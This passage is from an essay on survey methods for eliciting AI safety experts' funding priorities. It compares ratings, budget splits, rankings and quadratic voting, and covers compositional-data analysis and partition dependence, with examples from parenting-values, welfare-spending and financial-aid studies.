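The distortion is more serious in *factor analysis*, which looks for a few underlying attitudes behind many answers. With ratings, it might show that some experts are enthusiastic about the whole field and others are lukewarm. With budget splits it can't, because the fixed total removes that difference. Dunlap and Cornwell (1994), in *Factor-Analysis of Ipsative Measures*, showed that a fixed total also creates artificial factors, one fewer than the number of measures, that set some measures against others. A researcher who analysed budget splits in the ordinary way could conclude that AI safety experts have divided into two camps,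 one favouring theory and the other testing, when the fixed total had produced the division.

In a rating survey, part of the apparent enthusiasm comes from people who give high ratings whatever the question. A fixed total usefully removes the effect of this habit. Chan (2003), in *Analyzing Ipsative Data in Psychological Research*, recognises this use of ipsative data but warns that ordinary factor analysis of them gives misleading results. Unfortunately, a fixed total also prevents respondents from expressing a sincere opinion that the whole field deserves more money.

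### Using ratios instead of shares

Statisticians call data that add up to a constant *compositional data*. The standard way to analyse them, which John Aitchison proposed in the 1980s, is to use the logarithms of the ratios between the parts rather than the parts themselves. The log-ratio of parts X and Y is log(X/Y), or log(X) − log(Y) (Greenacre, 2021, *Compositional data analysis*). If an expert gives 40 points to monitoring and 20 to interpretability, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 0.69. If she gives 20 and 40, the logarithm is −0.69, so the two opposite opinions are equally far from zero.

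Unlike raw shares, ratios don't depend on what else is on the list. If a researcher deletes a third area and rescales the remaining points to 100, the shares of monitoring and interpretability both rise, but monitoring still has twice interpretability's share. An area's raw share could differ between two surveys just because one listed more areas.

When the budget is new money, the researcher should add each area's present funding to its allocation before taking the ratio. Daniel gave monitoring $14.3 million and confidential computing $15.7 million, so a plain ratio would suggest that he valued confidential computing slightly more. With present funding included, monitoring has $34.3 million and confidential computing has $25.7 million, a ratio of 4 to 3. If returns are logarithmic, that ratio is how much he values monitoring relative to confidential computing. This calculation works only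 if the survey stated present funding and Daniel believed the figures.

This doesn't work for interpretability, because Daniel gave it nothing. On the scale where monitoring is worth 4, his zero shows only that he values interpretability at no more than 7. He would have given the same answer whether he valued it at 6 or at 1.

Zero has no logarithm, so researchers usually replace it with a small number before computing log-ratios. *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* did this with data from players who divided 40 points among three accounts. The choice of number can change the result a lot. If a researcher replaced Daniel's zero with $1 million, the log-ratio of his new money for interpretability to that for confidential computing would be −2.8. With $100,000, it would be −5.1. An average over a small panel could therefore depend heavily on a number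 that no expert gave, even though the zero may have been a carefully considered answer.

Greenacre and Erb (2026), in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, argue that ratios are often unnecessary. Aitchison developed ratio methods mainly for incomplete lists, such as measurements of only five of the many minerals in a rock sample. They say researchers can analyse the shares directly if the list covers everything the total could be spent on. Their main example is a survey of how 980 people in the UK divided a day among 14 activities. Almost half the entries are zeros, which are a problem only if researchers take logarithms. The negative correlations are also real, since an extra hour of work leaves one less hour for other activities.

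Greenacre and Erb count budgets among these complete data. An AI safety survey would qualify only if its list covered every area an expert might want to fund, perhaps with a row for "everything else". Greenacre and Erb are right that the trade-off between areas is real, because a dollar spent on monitoring can't also pay for interpretability. But the correlations are poor evidence about what experts think of each area. An expert may give less to interpretability to fund more monitoring, without thinking any less of interpretability.

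### Why make experts choose?

A foundation with $30 million has to divide it among research areas. If its advisers only rate the areas, its staff must decide how many dollars a half-point difference in the average rating is worth, and they may know less about this than the advisers do. The Copenhagen Consensus Center says its process puts "prices and sizes on the menu". Advisers who haven't seen the prices can truthfully rate every area highly, but those ratings won't help the foundation divide its money.

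Raters can also praise one item without marking down another. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Lognormal Ipsative Model for Multidimensional Compositional Items*, give the example of a student who takes a test of career interests and ticks the middle of the scale for every career, which leaves the careers adviser with nothing to say. They recommend formats that make people choose, including one in which respondents divide a fixed number of points among several statements. With 100 points to divide among four careers, the student can still give each one 25, but she can show a preference for one only by taking points from the others.

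A split also lets people express how strongly they feel. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023) makes this case for *cumulative voting*, in which citizens spread a fixed number of points over proposals for public spending. A voter who cares about one proposal much more than the others can put most of her points there, which gives minorities a better chance of being heard. Likewise, an expert who thinks one area is worth more than all the others combined can give it 80 points, while on a five-point scale she can give it at most a 5.

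Dividing a budget corrects well for experts' politeness, but it does little to limit their self-interest when they may receive the money. An expert who wants funding for her own laboratory can give its area all 100 points, and she loses something by exaggerating only if she cares about the other areas. In a rating, the most she can do is give her own area a 5 and every other area a 1, and those low ratings would look odd.

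### What a fixed total hides

An expert who believes that every area is underfunded can't say so in a budget split. Her points must add up to 100, as must those of a colleague who would halve the field's funding, so if they agree about the relative value of the areas, their answers will be identical. This is a serious loss when a single funder expects to more than double its giving in a year, because funders then also need advice on the total.

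The simplest remedy is to ask about the total separately. *A dynamic method of citizen preference revelation* proposes a more ambitious survey for local government, in which citizens choose services within the actual budget but also consider their own share of the taxes that fund those services. AI safety experts don't pay for the research they recommend, so they would need some other reason to limit what they ask for. A survey could also let experts leave part of the budget unspent.

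Asking experts to reallocate all existing money creates another difficulty, because they may have to propose cuts. Ozdemir, Johnson and Whittington (2016), in *Ideology, public goods and welfare valuation*, found that respondents, including conservatives, were reluctant to approve cuts in public programmes once they saw exactly what they would have to give up. Experts might be even more reluctant if the cuts would cost colleagues their jobs. Daniel might then leave interpretability at $60 million even though his own beliefs imply $50 million. A survey could check for this reluctance by asking about gains and losses separately. *Budget priorities and community perceptions of service quality and importance* (2012) asked residents of Oshkosh, Wisconsin, to allocate both a large increase in the city's budget and a large reduction. If AI safety experts protected an area from cuts but gave it none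 of an increase, a funder would learn that they wanted to keep it at its present size.

The strongest objection is that a budget split makes experts compare fields they don't know. To divide a budget among all 105 areas in the O'Brien survey, a typical respondent would have needed a view on about 95 areas she hadn't rated. With 100 points, she would also have had less than one point per area. *Choosing a Suitable Requirement Prioritization Method* (2024), a review of how software developers decide which features to build, calls this shortage of points the main problem with the 100-point method and mentions increasing the number of points as a solution. A thousand points would make the arithmetic easier, but the experts would know no more about the areas they hadn't rated.

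When an expert divides a budget, ignorance of one area can distort the amounts given to the others, which doesn't happen with ratings. Suppose Daniel knows little about confidential computing and puts its value at 4 instead of 3. With a budget of $100 million, he gives it $48.5 million rather than $37.5 million. The difference comes out of the areas he understands. Although he has judged interpretability correctly, its share drops by almost a third, from $19.2 million to $13.1 million.

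Researchers could let each expert divide money only among the areas she knows, and then compare ratios, which don't depend on the rest of her list. If one expert compares interpretability with monitoring and another compares monitoring with confidential computing, the two ratios together give an indirect comparison between interpretability and confidential computing. This works only if some experts know more than one field. If nobody on the panel understands both secure hardware and the theory of deep learning, and no chain of other experts links the two fields, the funder will have to compare them without the panel's help.

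## Do ratings and budget splits rank areas alike?

Daniel can rate interpretability highest and give it nothing from a new budget without contradicting himself. But the answer format alone can also change the numbers people give. To isolate this effect, psychologists have asked people for the same judgement in both formats.

Doyle and colleagues (1997), in *Judging Relative Importance*, compared *direct rating*, in which people score each item separately, with *point allocation*, in which they divide 100 points among the items. The items were attributes that matter to a decision, as price and safety matter to someone buying a car. The two methods produced very different sets of weights. A simple model of how people assign weights predicted the differences. In this model, each method has its own consistent bias, so a researcher can't treat one set of weights as the truth and correct the other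 to match it.

According to *Elicitation and Context Effects in Judgments*, people's ratings typically fall in nearly equal steps from the highest-ranked item to the lowest, while the points they divide among items drop steeply at first and then level off. The table uses made-up answers to show how this difference could affect a funder who divides $100 million among five research areas in proportion to the answers.

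| Area's rank | Rating (0–10) | Money, from ratings | Money, from points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | $25.7 million | $40 million |
| 2 | 8 | $22.9 million | $25 million |
| 3 | 7 | $20.0 million | $16 million |
| 4 | 6 | $17.1 million | $11 million |
| 5 | 5 | $14.3 million | $8 million |

The two formats rank the areas identically, but dividing points gives the top area $14 million more than rating does. Allocations also drop steeply after the top choices when the problem itself involves a fixed sum, such as a budget, so a survey can't avoid this by replacing points with dollars. The steep drop may be accurate, though. If the best area does five times as much good per dollar as the fifth, the points in the table are closer to the truth than the ratings.

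### Asking the same people twice

Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000), in *Testing the reliability of weight elicitation methods*, had people weight attributes on two occasions. Ratings changed less than points did. The researchers then applied the weights from each occasion to simulated options. The same option won on both occasions 88% of the time with ratings and 74% of the time with points, so the winner changed more than twice as often with points. Participants also preferred rating.

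A foundation could face the same problem if it asked advisers to weight importance, tractability and the quality of the research team before it scored grant applications. If the advisers behaved like these participants, asking them to divide points a second time would change the winning application about one time in four. Some of these changes would matter little, because a small shift in the weights is most likely to produce a different winner when the top two applications are nearly tied.

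People's inconsistency also makes it harder to compare formats. If Ruth's points in March differ from her points in April, some of the difference between her points and her ratings comes from the same inconsistency. A researcher who uses each format only once can't separate that inconsistency from an effect of the format.

An expert who gave every area a 5 each time would be consistent, but the answers would be useless. Bottomley and Doyle (2013), in *Comparing the validity of numerical judgments*, therefore tested both methods on a task with right answers, judging the lengths of lines in bar charts. Individuals were more accurate when they rated the lines than when they divided 100 points among them, and different people's ratings agreed more closely than their point allocations did. But when the researchers combined individual judgements into group estimates, the two methods were equally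 accurate. Correcting for each method's known bias improved the ratings but not the point allocations.

Pooling probably removed the difference because people's errors in dividing points partly cancelled out. The difference is therefore a reason to prefer ratings for a panel of three or four experts, but not for a panel of fifty. Even for the small panel it is a fairly weak reason, because Bottomley and Doyle tested how well people put numbers on the lengths of lines, which they could see clearly and had no incentive to exaggerate. AI safety experts could win grants by exaggerating the value of an area, and their main difficulty is knowing what $10 million of research would achieve.

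### What parents want in a child

The 1980 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, included an experiment that compared ratings with rankings. Like a budget split, a ranking makes people move one item down when they move another up. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) found that the two methods put people's values in a similar average order but implied different underlying attitudes.

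*The Measurement of Values for Children*, a paper on the same survey, gives detailed figures for parents. The survey assigned people to the formats at random. One group, which included 655 parents, picked the three most desirable and the three least important of 13 qualities a child might have, then the top and bottom quality from those. Another 318 parents rated each quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

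The average orders from the two formats were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.966, where 1 would mean identical orders. No quality moved by more than two places. Honesty ranked first in both formats, and the lowest-ranked quality in both was acting as a boy or girl should. The distances between qualities were less alike, as these five qualities show.

| Quality | Rankings: among the three most desirable | Ratings: "extremely important" |
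|---|---|---|
| Honest | 66% | 66% |
| Good sense and judgement | 41% | 40% |
| Obeys parents | 32% | 45% |
| Neat and clean | 6% | 25% |
| Good student | 6% | 24% |

Eleven times as many parents put honesty in their top three qualities as put being a good student there. When parents rated the qualities instead, fewer than three times as many called honesty extremely important as said the same of being a good student. The two measures differ slightly, since each parent could choose only three top qualities but could call all 13 extremely important. But even when both formats were scored on the same five-point scale, the average scores for the 13 qualities spanned 2.3 points in the rankings and only 0.9 in the ratings.

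The relations among the qualities differed even more. Parents who gave high ratings to qualities of self-direction, such as good judgement and curiosity, also tended to rate obedience and good manners highly, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two underlying attitudes. In the rankings, these two groups of qualities were at opposite ends of a single scale. This is evidence against the idea, described in Krosnick and Alwin's *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, that associations between values should stay the same however researchers measure them.

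*The Measurement of Values for Children* suggests that some parents rate everything highly, which makes all the ratings rise and fall together. Ranking prevents this but, like a budget split, makes some qualities appear to oppose others. But ranking doesn't determine which qualities end up on the same side, so it is still informative that obedience and good manners group together.

Researchers disagree about whether rankings or ratings measure values better. Parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion accounted for 44% of the variation in where they stood between self-direction and conformity when they ranked the qualities, and 27% when they rated them. *The Measurement of Values for Children* counts this in favour of rankings, because earlier research had linked these values to social class. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*,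 argue that ratings are more valid. The dispute matters less for AI safety than for sociology, because a funder wants to know which experts are right about the research, and an expert's answers aren't more accurate just because her background predicts them.

### Which kind of agreement a funder needs

Two formats can agree on the average order of the items, the distances between them, or the order each individual gives. Evidence of one kind of agreement is often mistaken for evidence of another.

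The parent studies provide strong evidence that ratings and budget splits produce the same average order, but no evidence about whether individual experts rank areas the same way in both, because each study used only one format. Suppose six experts rate monitoring above interpretability and six do the reverse. If all twelve switch sides when they divide a budget, the panel's average order may not change, even though every expert has contradicted her own ratings.

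*The Measurement of Values for Children* reviews earlier studies that compared the orders individuals gave to lists of general values when rating and when ranking. The two orders matched much less well for individuals than for averages, mainly because people who rate can give several values the same score. Such ties are less worrying than reversals. If Ruth gives two areas a 4 and later ranks one above the other, she has added detail without changing her mind. She contradicts herself only if she rates one area higher and ranks the other higher, so a study of experts should count ties and reversals separately.

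A foundation that only wants a shortlist of five areas to investigate can rely on the average order. The experiment with parents suggests that, with a large panel, ratings and budget splits would produce much the same list. Individual experts' orders matter more when the panel is small, because a few reversals may not cancel out, or when the foundation plans to follow one adviser's recommendations in a particular field.

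A foundation dividing money needs to know how far apart the areas are, such as whether the first deserves slightly more than the fifth or five times as much. The formats differ most reliably in these distances. A high correlation between two rankings, even one of 0.966, does not show how large the distances are.

### Support with a price attached

Rating an area highly costs the respondent nothing. Surveys about public spending have measured how much support survives when the question mentions a cost.

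*Public Opinion and the Politics of Social Investment* (Busemeyer, 2017) reports a telephone survey of 8,905 people in eight Western European countries. Interviewers asked whether people agreed that "the government should increase spending on education". For a random three-quarters of the sample, they added one of three conditions to the statement.

| Condition | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
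| Even if it implies higher taxes | 48% |
| Even if it implies a higher public debt | 41% |
| Even if it implies cuts in other areas such as pensions | 26% |

A large majority supported more spending on education, but only a small minority did when it meant spending less on something else. Busemeyer and Garritzmann (2017), in *Public opinion on policy and budgetary trade-offs in European welfare states*, add that conflicts over how to divide welfare spending have different political dynamics from conflicts over the total. An expert might likewise be happy to ask funders for a larger AI safety budget but reluctant to take money from a neighbouring area.

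Someone can sincerely want more money for schools and also refuse to pay for it out of pensions, so the fall from 71% to 26% doesn't show that the first group gave false answers. Nor does it show that people value pensions more than education, because swaps in both directions were unpopular in the same survey. Interviewers asked a random half of the sample whether the government should cut pensions and unemployment benefits to spend more on education and families, and asked the other half about the opposite swap. Only 11% agreed with the first proposal and 8% with the second, while 72% and 75% disagreed.

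A researcher who asked only about cutting pensions could have concluded that Europeans put pensions first, and one who asked only about cutting education could have concluded that they put education first. People probably disliked the cuts themselves, whatever the money would have paid for. *Public opinion on welfare state recalibration in times of austerity* (2022), which reports two survey experiments in three European countries, also found that trade-offs were unpopular, but people still clearly gave high priority to pensions and education, medium priority to family policies and low priority to labour market policies.

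Personal interest explained some of the opposition to the swaps. Even among people with small children at home, who stood to gain, 63% opposed cutting pensions and benefits to pay for education and families, compared with 75% of everyone else. Among people aged 65 and over, 79% were opposed, compared with 70% of younger people.

A survey of AI safety experts could check for the same reluctance by asking half of them whether to move money from evaluations to interpretability, and the other half whether to move it the other way.

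### Answers and later behaviour

A format can also be judged by how well it predicts what people do. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *I Can Show What I Really Like*, compared rating scales with quadratic voting, in which people spend a fixed budget of credits on votes and each further vote for the same item takes more credits than the last. The team's own summary, Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022), describes the experiments, whose participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

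In one experiment, participants used either ratings or quadratic votes to judge which social causes the government should spend money on. They then entered a lottery for $35 and said how much of the prize they would donate to each of several charities for those causes. Quadratic votes matched the donations better than ratings did. Quadratic voting also did better than ratings in a second experiment, about what makes watching a video enjoyable. Small credit budgets worked less well than medium and large ones.

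The result most relevant to budget splits came from a third experiment, in which the researchers kept the fixed budget but made every vote use the same share of it. This is close to dividing 100 points, except that people could also vote against an item. This format predicted donations no better than ratings did. That is surprising because people donated by dividing a $35 prize, which is itself a kind of budget split, so a similar format should have had an advantage. The researchers call this result preliminary, and a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. If the finding holds up, a fixed total alone does not make people's answers more realistic.

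Donations are an imperfect standard too. A participant might want the government to spend heavily on a cause but think a charity could do little about it, or she might want to keep the $35 for herself.

*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) surveyed a representative sample of US citizens on ten policy issues. It randomly assigned people to one of three formats: a rating of how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy, the same rating followed by a question about how important the issue was to them personally, or quadratic voting. Participants could then take action, for example by donating to a group that campaigns for gun control or writing to a senator about the minimum wage.

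Simple ratings did reasonably well at identifying the people who cared enough to act. Multiplying each rating by the answer to the question about personal importance improved the predictions. Quadratic voting improved them most consistently, partly because it separated people who would all have given the same extreme rating. A survey designer who finds quadratic voting too complicated can therefore get some of the benefit from one extra rating.

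Quadratic voting also distinguished people who would personally benefit from a policy from people it wouldn't affect, while ratings gave only limited information about this. Political scientists would count that as an improvement because they want to know what drives people's opinions, but it should worry a funder whose advisers work in the areas they are judging. If those advisers have to choose between areas, their answers could reveal more about their own laboratories' need for money as well as more about their convictions.

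### From taxpayers to a panel of specialists

None of these experiments tested AI safety experts, but some of the findings should still apply to them because they come from the format rather than the respondents. Experts can rate everything highly, just as parents can, and a fixed total forces both groups to make trade-offs.

The size of the effects is much less certain. Experts who advise funders know that money is limited, so they may already allow for the cost when they say an area deserves more. In that case, naming a cost would reduce their support by less than the 45 percentage points Busemeyer found. But a researcher whose salary depends on one area has at least as much reason to resist a cut to it as a pensioner has to resist a cut to pensions. A survey of taxpayers can't show which of these effects is larger.

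AI safety surveys may also produce bigger differences between the two formats than the laboratory experiments did. Doyle and colleagues asked for the relative importance of the attributes in both formats. But a survey that asks experts to rate the value of solving a problem and then to divide new money changes the question as well as the format.

Small panels can rely least on the finding that the parents' average orders agreed closely, because it came from nearly a thousand people. If individual ratings of a quality had a standard deviation of 0.8, an average over 318 parents would have a standard error of less than 0.05, while the average gap between neighbouring qualities was about 0.08. With four raters, the standard error would be 0.4, five times the gap. A panel that small could easily produce two different orders even if it used the same format twice.

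A useful experiment on experts would therefore need to have them repeat a task. Researchers could give thirty or more experts the same ten areas, with the same figures for current spending, and ask in both formats how much good the next $10 million would do. Half the experts would rate first and half would divide points first, with a few weeks between the tasks, and everyone would later repeat one of them. If an expert's ratings differed from her points no more than her two sets of points differed from each other, there would be little reason to attribute the difference to the format.

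## How much does the list of areas shape the answers?

Whoever writes a budget survey has to decide how finely to divide the field. Tests for dangerous capabilities could be one item or three, covering weapons, hacking and deception. An expert with a settled view should give the three items the same total as she would have given the single one. In experiments, though, people often give split items a much larger total. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*, the tendency of an allocation to change when the same things are grouped or split differently.

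### Why splitting an area raises its share

The usual explanation is that people start near an equal split and then adjust too little. With five areas on the list, a respondent starts at about 20% for each and moves points towards the areas she prefers. If dangerous-capability tests are split into three items, the list has seven items and each starts at about 14%. The three parts together start at 3/7, or about 43%, up from 20%, and the other four areas drop from 80% to 57%.

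The paper *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* builds a statistical model on this idea. A simplified version is:

answer = w × starting share + (1 − w) × preferred share

Here w is 0 for someone who ignores the starting point and 1 for someone who never leaves it. If an expert thinks the tests deserve 40% and her w is 0.5, she answers 30% when they are listed as one item and 41% when they are listed as three. The second answer is close to her view only by coincidence. If she thought they deserved 10%, she would answer 15% and 26%.

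### How large is the effect?

Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, asked graduate students how a university should divide its financial aid among applicants from different income brackets. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated the experiment with 121 people, mostly undergraduates, at another American university. Everyone saw six brackets. One group's list split family incomes up to $75,000 into five brackets, while the other group's list covered the same range with one. The instructions said people could give any bracket 0% or 100%.

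The table shows these results beside those of an experiment by Fox and colleagues on hypothetical donations to one international and four local charity funds.

| What people funded | How the list presented it | Share under an equal split | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families with incomes up to $75,000 | Five of six brackets | 83% | 95% |
| Families with incomes up to $75,000 | One of six brackets | 17% | 49% |
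| International charity fund | One of five funds | 20% | 21% |
| International charity fund | One of two groups, the other being "local" | 50% | 55% |

The donors hardly moved from an equal split. The participants advising on aid moved much further, presumably because they wanted to favour poorer families, but the two groups still ended up 45 percentage points apart, compared with 48 in the original experiment.

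Decision analysts had found something similar earlier. They often use a *value tree*, a diagram that breaks broad objectives into specific attributes. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) gave people trees with the same three objectives, broken into three, four, five or six attributes. People put more weight on the more detailed parts of the tree. This *splitting bias* appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgements of whole options.

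Weber and colleagues suggest instead that the bias arises because attributes are easier to notice and remember when they are spelled out. If they are right, a detailed list may sometimes improve the answers. Reading "tests for deception" may remind an expert of a good reason to fund evaluations, and the extra money she gives them would then partly correct an oversight. But for the comparison to be fair, she would need equally detailed reminders about the other areas.

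### Where the effect is weaker

Retirement savings are a useful comparison because the money is real. Benartzi and Thaler (2001), in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans*, found that some people divide their contributions evenly across all the funds on offer, so those whose plans offer more share funds end up with more shares. However, later records of more than 570,000 American savers showed only a marginal relation between the funds on offer and the share of savings invested in shares. Most of these savers picked a few funds, typically fewer than four, and divided their money evenly among them. The number they picked didn't depend on how many the plan offered.

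AI safety experts might treat a long list in the same way. Given 105 areas, an expert would more likely pick five or ten and divide the money among them than start from an equal split. The number of areas in each category would then affect her answer only by influencing which ones she picked.

Some forms of grouping also matter less than others. Zax, Bass and colleagues tested an earlier claim that people's choice of sweets depends on how the varieties are divided among bowls. They ran three experiments with 300 people and found no clear effect. Dividing a research budget is more like the financial aid task, in which people assigned percentages to abstract categories, than like picking sweets from a bowl.

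Averages can also exaggerate the bias. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that group averages tend towards equal weights even when individuals' weights are far from equal. If three experts each give all their money to a different area, the average is a third for each area, although nobody divided the money equally. This is a fair criticism of studies that report only averages, but it can't explain much of the financial aid result. The two groups' averages were 45 points apart, with standard deviations of 8 and 16 points, so their answers hardly overlapped and most individuals must have been influenced by the brackets they saw.

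Splitting an area can even lower its share. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which this sometimes happened, and proposes that people's answers mainly reflect how they rank the items rather than how strongly they prefer them. Suppose an expert always gives three areas 50, 30 and 20 points in order of preference, and four areas 40, 30, 20 and 10. If her favourite area is split in two and she ranks both halves at the top, its share rises from 50 to 70. If she finds neither half impressive on its own and ranks both at the bottom, its share falls to 30.

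### Does expertise help?

Fox and colleagues found weaker partition dependence among people who had more experience telling the options apart or stronger preferences. This is encouraging for surveys of specialists, but the study tested experience with wine, measured by how many bottles people had consumed. Leonardo Cohen, who reviewed a plan to repeat the study, doubted that this was a good measure of expertise (*Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence*, PCI Registered Reports, 2022).

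Professionals show this bias too. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias* found it among employees of an electric utility weighing the environmental and economic effects of ways to expand the power system. Xing and colleagues cite a study in which primary care providers were less likely to choose more aggressive treatments when the list grouped them together than when it named each one.

A personal stake didn't seem to reduce the brackets' influence either. In Xing and colleagues' first experiment, the 71 participants who were receiving financial aid themselves gave slightly more to poorer families than the others did (74% against 69%), but there was no evidence that the brackets influenced them less.

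An AI safety expert probably has firm views about her own area and vaguer ones about the others, so the list would most influence her answers about areas she doesn't know.

### Twenty categories or 105 sub-areas

O'Brien and colleagues asked for ratings, but a funder could easily reuse their list for a budget split. Each of the 20 categories has three to seven sub-areas. That number reflects partly the existing literature and partly the researchers' judgement about how to cover the field without making the survey too long, so it doesn't measure how much money a category needs.

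If experts divided a budget over the 20 categories, each category's share would start at 1/20, or 5%. If they divided it over the 105 sub-areas, a category with seven sub-areas would start at 7/105 and one with three at 3/105. The last column shows each sub-area's starting share if experts first divided the money among categories and then within each one.

| Category | Sub-areas | Category's start, split over categories | Category's start, split over sub-areas | One sub-area's start, two stages |
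|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 7 | 5% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Hardware and infrastructure security | 7 | 5% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Multi-agent interactions | 6 | 5% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Science of evaluation | 5 | 5% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Evaluations for specific dangers | 4 | 5% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 5% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

If experts divided $100 million among sub-areas instead of categories, interpretability's starting amount would rise from $5 million to $6.7 million, while the amount for evaluations of specific dangers would fall to $3.8 million. Yet three of the four evaluation sub-areas came in the top five when experts rated them. Experts who feel strongly about these evaluations would presumably move money towards them, but they would have to move more to reach the same amount.

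### What ratings escape

Experts who rate areas aren't dividing a total, so they have no equal split to start from. But the same problem arises if a funder divides money in proportion to the ratings. If five areas all get a 4, each receives 20% of the budget. If one of them is split into three parts that also get a 4, those parts together receive 12 of the 28 rating points, again 43%. Ratings that bunch near the top of the scale therefore produce a nearly equal split, without any of the experts intending it.

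Splitting a field into sub-areas also affects how many places it takes up in a ranking. All six multi-agent sub-areas came in the top 18, and three of them made the published list of fifteen. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a sign of growing concern about systems in which many AI agents interact. But at most seven people rated each one, and they were probably much the same people each time, because respondents chose a whole category and then rated its sub-areas. If the survey had listed multi-agent research as a single area, the same opinions would have filled one place on the list instead of three.

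Experts may also give broad and narrow areas similar ratings even though solving the broad one would achieve more. The survey described data-centre security as including secure enclaves (protected parts of a chip), continuous monitoring and supply-chain checks, each of which was also covered by another entry in the same category. Solving data-centre security should therefore be at least roughly as important as solving any one of these for data centres. But it scored 4.14 for importance, while confidential computing, which relies on secure enclaves, and supply-chain integrity both scored 4.57, with seven people rating each entry. These scores could still be consistent, because the narrower entries have uses outside data centres, but there is no sign in them that raters allowed for breadth.

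von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found a related error. Salary should count for more in a choice between jobs when the offers differ by $30,000 than when they differ by $300. In their experiments, people adjusted their weights less than this logic requires. Economists have found a similar insensitivity to size when they ask what people would pay for a public good.

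An area's breadth would distort the results less if experts estimated actual quantities. Suppose solving an area would avert 30 units of harm, and $10 million would solve 10% of it, averting 3 units. If the area is split into three equal parts, solving one part would avert 10 units, and $10 million would solve 30% of that part, still averting 3 units. Agreement scores from 1 to 5 don't change in proportion to these quantities, so the promise score can depend on how the area is divided.

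### Overlapping and missing areas

Two of the survey's top ten areas are cyber evaluations, ranked fifth, and quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities, ranked ninth. The first tests whether a model can exploit or defend against security weaknesses, and the second models threats and evaluates the danger from such abilities. They belong to different categories, but O'Brien and colleagues cite the same work by the UK's AI Security Institute as an example of both. A foundation that funded each of the top ten separately could pay for much of the same research twice. Researchers should therefore group overlapping areas before publishing a ranking and report a range for each group, which for these two would be promise scores of 18.06 to 19.13.

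An area that isn't on the list can't get a score. Respondents suggested 16 more research directions in their written comments, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend letting people add areas in future. They also deliberately left out governance and research on social factors, so their ranking can't show whether the next $10 million would do more good in those areas.

People who have already answered a survey won't rate areas added while it is running. A survey that drops any area with fewer than three ratings would probably drop most late additions. It would be better to ask for missing areas in a short first round and have everyone rate the complete list in a second.

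A budget split can include a row for "everything else", but the habit of splitting equally affects that row too. If it were added to the 20 categories, it would start at 1/21, or 4.8%, whether the missing areas deserved 1% or 30%.

### What a survey designer can do

Telling people about the problem isn't enough to prevent it. In a second experiment, Xing and colleagues showed 98 people both sets of income brackets and had them choose which set to fill in by the last digit of their student number. The brackets still had a clear effect on the answers, even though participants could see that they were arbitrary.

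Splitting the budget in two stages, first among categories and then within them, prevents a category from gaining money just because it has more sub-areas, but it makes the choice of categories matter more. In the charity experiment, grouping the local funds under one heading raised the international fund's share from 21% to 55%. Two stages make sense when the categories correspond to real decisions, such as a foundation's separate programmes, and are harder to justify when the categories were created for the survey. Cohen warned that many people wouldn't understand a second split that again adds up to 100%. He suggested making the second set of amounts add up to whatever the category received in the first, so an expert who gives security $40 million would then divide that $40 million among its sub-areas.

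Researchers can also randomise the grouping, so that half the experts see dangerous-capability tests as one item and half see them as three. This shows how large the bias is, though it doesn't remove it from anyone's answer. The method needs a fairly large panel. With 25 experts in each half and a standard deviation of 16 points, as in the more varied of the two financial aid groups, the difference between the halves would have a standard error of nearly 5 points. A 5-point effect could therefore easily be chance, though a 45-point effect would be obvious. O'Brien and colleagues randomised the order of their items, which is good practice but doesn't test the grouping.

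If each expert answers under both groupings, researchers can try to estimate her preferred share and correct for the starting point. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias* did this with the utility employees, who gave one set of weights from a flat list and another from a tree. Such corrections depend heavily on the model. The simplified formula, applied to the average answers in the financial aid experiment, implies that participants wanted to give poorer families 119% of the money. Participants evidently didn't adjust by the same proportion under both sets of brackets, so a survey should publish the original answers beside any corrected ones.

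Experts need to know present spending, but showing it to them may also give them a new starting point. If Daniel began by dividing his $30 million of new money in proportion to what the three areas already have, interpretability would start at $20 million, compared with $10 million under an equal split. His own beliefs imply that it should get nothing. A survey could reduce this risk by stating clearly that the new money need not follow the existing pattern, though the financial aid experiments suggest that instructions alone achieve little.

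Finally, a survey could let respondents merge areas they can't tell apart. An expert who sees no difference between the two cyber entries could merge them to avoid giving the same work two starting shares. Researchers could still compare her answer with a colleague's by adding the colleague's two amounts, but they couldn't tell how she would have divided hers. None of these experiments tested merging, so researchers should run a pilot to check whether it changes the totals before a funder relies on it.

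## What does contingent valuation teach about naming sums of money?

Researchers who ask experts to divide a budget set the total themselves. They could instead ask about one area at a time, either how much money it deserves or whether it is worth a stated sum. Economists use contingent valuation to ask the public such questions. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers had carried out at least 7,500 studies with this and other stated preference methods by 2011. The results can affect how much a polluter owes in damages, and after a large oil spill Exxon's consultants gathered evidence against the method. The dispute that followed is useful to anyone who wants experts to put a price on research.

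### How to build the question

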